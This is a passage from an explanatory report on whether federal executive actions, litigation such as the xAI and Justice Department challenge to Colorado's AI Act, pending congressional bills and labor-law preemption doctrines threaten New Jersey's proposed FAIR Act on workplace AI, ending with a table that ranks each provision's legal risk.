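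The order also tied federal money to states' AI laws. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider making their discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enact such a law or, if it already had one, not to enforce it during the grant.

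Suppose a federal agency offered New Jersey $20 million over three years on that condition. If the state accepted, its labor commissioner could not fine employers under the FAIR Act during those years. Workers could probably still sue, because the agreement would bind only the state. New Jersey could also challenge the condition, since Congress controls federal spending and an agency generally needs its permission to add conditions. The FAIR Act cannot lead to any of this until it becomes law.

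The administration's later actions have not overridden any state law either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the administration published a framework that asked Congress for a national standard. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, federal regulation would override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if no federal statute expressly overrides the state law. Colorado had already repealed that act, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

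The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts do not have to agree with it.

The executive order directed the commission to explain when federal rules against deception override state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". That argument applies poorly to the FAIR Act. If a hospital's software stops counting how far applicants live from work, its ranking changes but does not become false, and a manager who overrules a score does not alter it.

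In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Its announced job is to police misuse of AI, not to challenge state laws.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

The closest the federal government has come to challenging a workplace-AI law is in a case about Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case later that month. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, employment lawyers at Proskauer said they thought this was the first time since the executive order that the government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

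The department based its argument on equal protection, not preemption. It said Colorado violated that constitutional guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The case also raised developers' free speech rights, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported.

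No court ruled on those arguments. The court paused enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law without the mandatory bias audits. It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed, because Colorado's attorney general was already skeptical of the original law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. But New Jersey's lawmakers could face the same pressure to weaken a law before a judge has found a legal flaw in it.

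Section 2(j) of the FAIR Act would be difficult to challenge on the same grounds, because it bars software from using race or sex, whereas the department complained that Colorado pushed companies to take them into account. The impact assessment is more open to that challenge, particularly if the final bill makes employers correct a disparate impact. In the case of the résumé filter whose pass rates had a ratio of 0.67, the department could argue that the employer would be tempted to raise the ratio by giving some applicants extra credit for their race. New Jersey could reply that the employer can drop a criterion, such as a penalty for résumé gaps, without considering anyone's race.

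An argument based on interstate commerce would probably fail, because the bill would apply equally to New Jersey companies and to out-of-state companies with employees there. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey refused to block the state's law protecting temporary workers, which staffing companies had challenged with a similar argument. A company could argue more plausibly that New Jersey was overreaching if the state applied the bill to an employee who lives and works in Pennsylvania for a New Jersey office.

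The department has continued to take part in such cases. In August 2026 it supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

### What Congress might do

The leading proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. An employer that buys software to rank its workers is not developing a model, so even that draft would probably have allowed most of the FAIR Act.

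The federal bill is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for "deployers and users" of AI, a group that should include employers.

A company that writes its own software is a harder case because it is both a developer and an employer. It could argue that New Jersey's independent impact assessment is a third-party audit of a developer. The state could reply that the company must get an assessment because it uses the software on workers, and that a company that only sold the software would not need one.

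In November 2026 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. That would favor the FAIR Act, but someone would have to decide which law was more protective. Suppose Congress required employers to explain each dismissal involving AI within a day, while New Jersey required 60 days' notice before employers used the AI. Workers might reasonably want both, and it isn't obvious which protects them more.

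The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires. Democrats will then hold both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the variation between states. Trump can still veto a bill that protects state laws, and Democrats have little reason to pass one that overrides them.

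### One national rule or many state rules

Vendors have the best case for a single rule, because a small company that sells scheduling software in 30 states might need 30 sets of notices and definitions. For example, New Jersey would require notice before an employer uses a system, while California's SB 947 requires it when the employer disciplines someone. Jack Ramirez of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association said of a bill on developers' disclosures that state rules cause problems for a product that "can cross states". Seewald reports that the association prefers a uniform federal framework.

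A strong national law could also do more for workers than any state law. A warehouse in Pennsylvania may use the same software as one across the Delaware River in New Jersey, but the FAIR Act would give only the New Jersey picker a right to see the scan log. On September 24, 2026, the day of the unions' launch in Trenton, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

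Supporters of state action can answer that a worker who loses a job to a faulty score this year cannot wait for Congress. Tech Policy Press describes federal preemption as especially worrying to unions because states and cities have long led on labor standards. Federal protection can also disappear when an administration changes. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board issued a memo calling for stronger enforcement against intrusive workplace surveillance, and an acting successor withdrew it in February 2025, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard.

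Separate state laws let lawmakers learn from one another's mistakes. New York City's hiring law defined automated tools so narrowly that most employers could avoid posting anything. If Congress had copied that definition and barred states from improving on it, employers nationwide could have done the same.

The case for uniformity is weaker for employers than for vendors. Employers already follow different state rules on wages and leave, and New Jersey's minimum wage is more than twice the federal one. Many of the FAIR Act's duties also arise at a particular workplace, such as having a manager check whether a conveyor jammed. A federal law that displaced those duties without replacing them would lower compliance costs by removing protections for workers. Floor preemption, which lets states exceed a federal minimum, would avoid that, but vendors would still face different state laws.

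### The National Labor Relations Act

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right of most private-sector workers to organize, bargain and act together. The National Labor Relations Board enforces it. The Act does not specify which state laws it displaces, so the Supreme Court has had to decide.

The *Garmon* doctrine, from a 1959 case, bars states from regulating conduct that the Act even arguably protects or prohibits, so that one board decides such cases under one set of rules. The *Machinists* doctrine, from a 1976 case, bars states from regulating conduct that Congress deliberately left unregulated. In that case, union members had refused to work overtime during contract negotiations, and Wisconsin ordered them to end the refusal. The Court ruled that the state could not forbid such tactics because Congress had left them to the two sides' bargaining and economic pressure.

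*Garmon* is a serious problem for the FAIR Act's ban on using monitoring tools to interfere with union activity. Federal law already generally prohibits employers from spying on organizers. If a warehouse pointed its loading-dock camera at organizers, the National Labor Relations Board could order it to stop but could not fine it. The FAIR Act's civil fines could reach $10,000 for each person affected. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule that barred the state from buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because a state may not add its own punishment for those violations. The ban in 2(j) on inferring union membership has a similar weakness.

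The Center for Labor and a Just Economy suggests that states may be able to avoid the problem by basing their rules on privacy or civil rights. In 1978, the Supreme Court let a store bring a trespass claim in state court against union pickets, because the state court had to decide only where the pickets stood, while the board would have considered why they were there. By the same reasoning, New Jersey could ban cameras in break rooms. The ban would let workers discuss a union there without being filmed, but a court enforcing it would need to know only where the camera was. If the law instead depended on whether the employer meant to watch organizers, the court would be deciding a question that belongs to the board.

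The requirement to notify unions is safer from federal preemption. An employer could argue under *Machinists* that 60 days' warning gives a union a bargaining advantage that Congress did not provide. But the bill would not require a private employer to negotiate during those 60 days or to accept any proposal. Workers without a union would get the same notice. New Jersey already requires employers to notify unions before mass layoffs.

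General rules on quotas, off-duty monitoring and human review are even less likely to be overridden, because they protect union and nonunion workers alike. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that required certain health benefits, even though employers and unions often bargain over benefits. States may set minimum standards, and employers and unions can bargain from there.

Lawyers disagree about how detailed those standards can be. In 1995 a federal appeals court in San Francisco struck down a county's wage rule for private construction, partly because it interfered too much with bargaining. The same court has since read that ruling narrowly. An employer might still cite it against a very specific rule on how managers must review dismissals.

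The Act does not cover state and local government employers, because Congress excluded them from its definition of an employer. New Jersey can therefore require a county to bargain over software that would cut jobs, but it could not impose the same duty on a private warehouse. If the county hired a private company to run its benefits call center, federal law would normally govern bargaining there, even though the agents were doing public work.

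### The provisions most at risk

Section 17 is the provision most likely to lose in court when it would void an arbitration agreement. In 2019 New Jersey banned advance waivers of rights under its Law Against Discrimination. In 2022 a state appeals court held that federal arbitration law overrode the ban when the waiver was an arbitration agreement. Section 17 would face the same objection. The federal law exempts some transport workers, and at least one appeals court has applied that exemption to a warehouse worker, so some warehouse pickers might avoid arbitration even if federal law overrides section 17.

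The public registry of impact assessments raises a free speech issue. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess and report how their services might harm children, because it forced them to express opinions on a disputed subject. New Jersey employers would have a weaker objection if an independent assessor wrote the report and the report consisted mostly of measurements, such as pass rates.

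Federal safety law could override section 2(h), the bill's ban on unsafe quotas. Once the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, sets a standard on a subject, a state generally needs an approved plan to keep its own. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy counts 28 states with such plans, but New Jersey's covers only public employees. OSHA has no general standard on the pace of work, so the state is free to act. If OSHA adopted one, as the Senate report on Amazon recommended for the hazards that cause muscle and joint injuries, New Jersey might no longer be able to enforce section 2(h) in private warehouses.

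The table ranks the provisions from most to least exposed.

| Provision | Main federal objection | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on waivers, applied to arbitration agreements (17) | Federal arbitration law | Very high |
| Rules on monitoring union activity and inferring union membership, for private employers | *Garmon* | High |
| Impact assessment and public registry (3) | Free speech, equal protection, a future law on AI audits | Moderate |
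| Vendor liability (20) | A future law protecting AI developers | Moderate |
| Ban on unsafe quotas (2(h)) | A future OSHA standard | Low at present |
| Notice to unions (6) | *Machinists* | Low |
| Limits on off-duty monitoring, human review and appeals | *Machinists* | Very low |
| Bargaining and severance for public employees (11–13) | No strong objection | Very low |

The middle of the ranking is the least certain because courts have not ruled on the Colorado arguments and Congress has not decided who counts as a developer.

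If a court struck down one provision, it would normally leave the others in force unless it concluded that the Legislature would not have wanted them without it. But a ruling against the arbitration provision could also weaken many provisions that are less likely to be struck down. A worker with a small claim might have to pursue it in private arbitration, without joining other workers. The labor commissioner, who is not a party to workers' arbitration agreements, could still penalize the employer, so workers would depend much more on how actively the state enforced the law.
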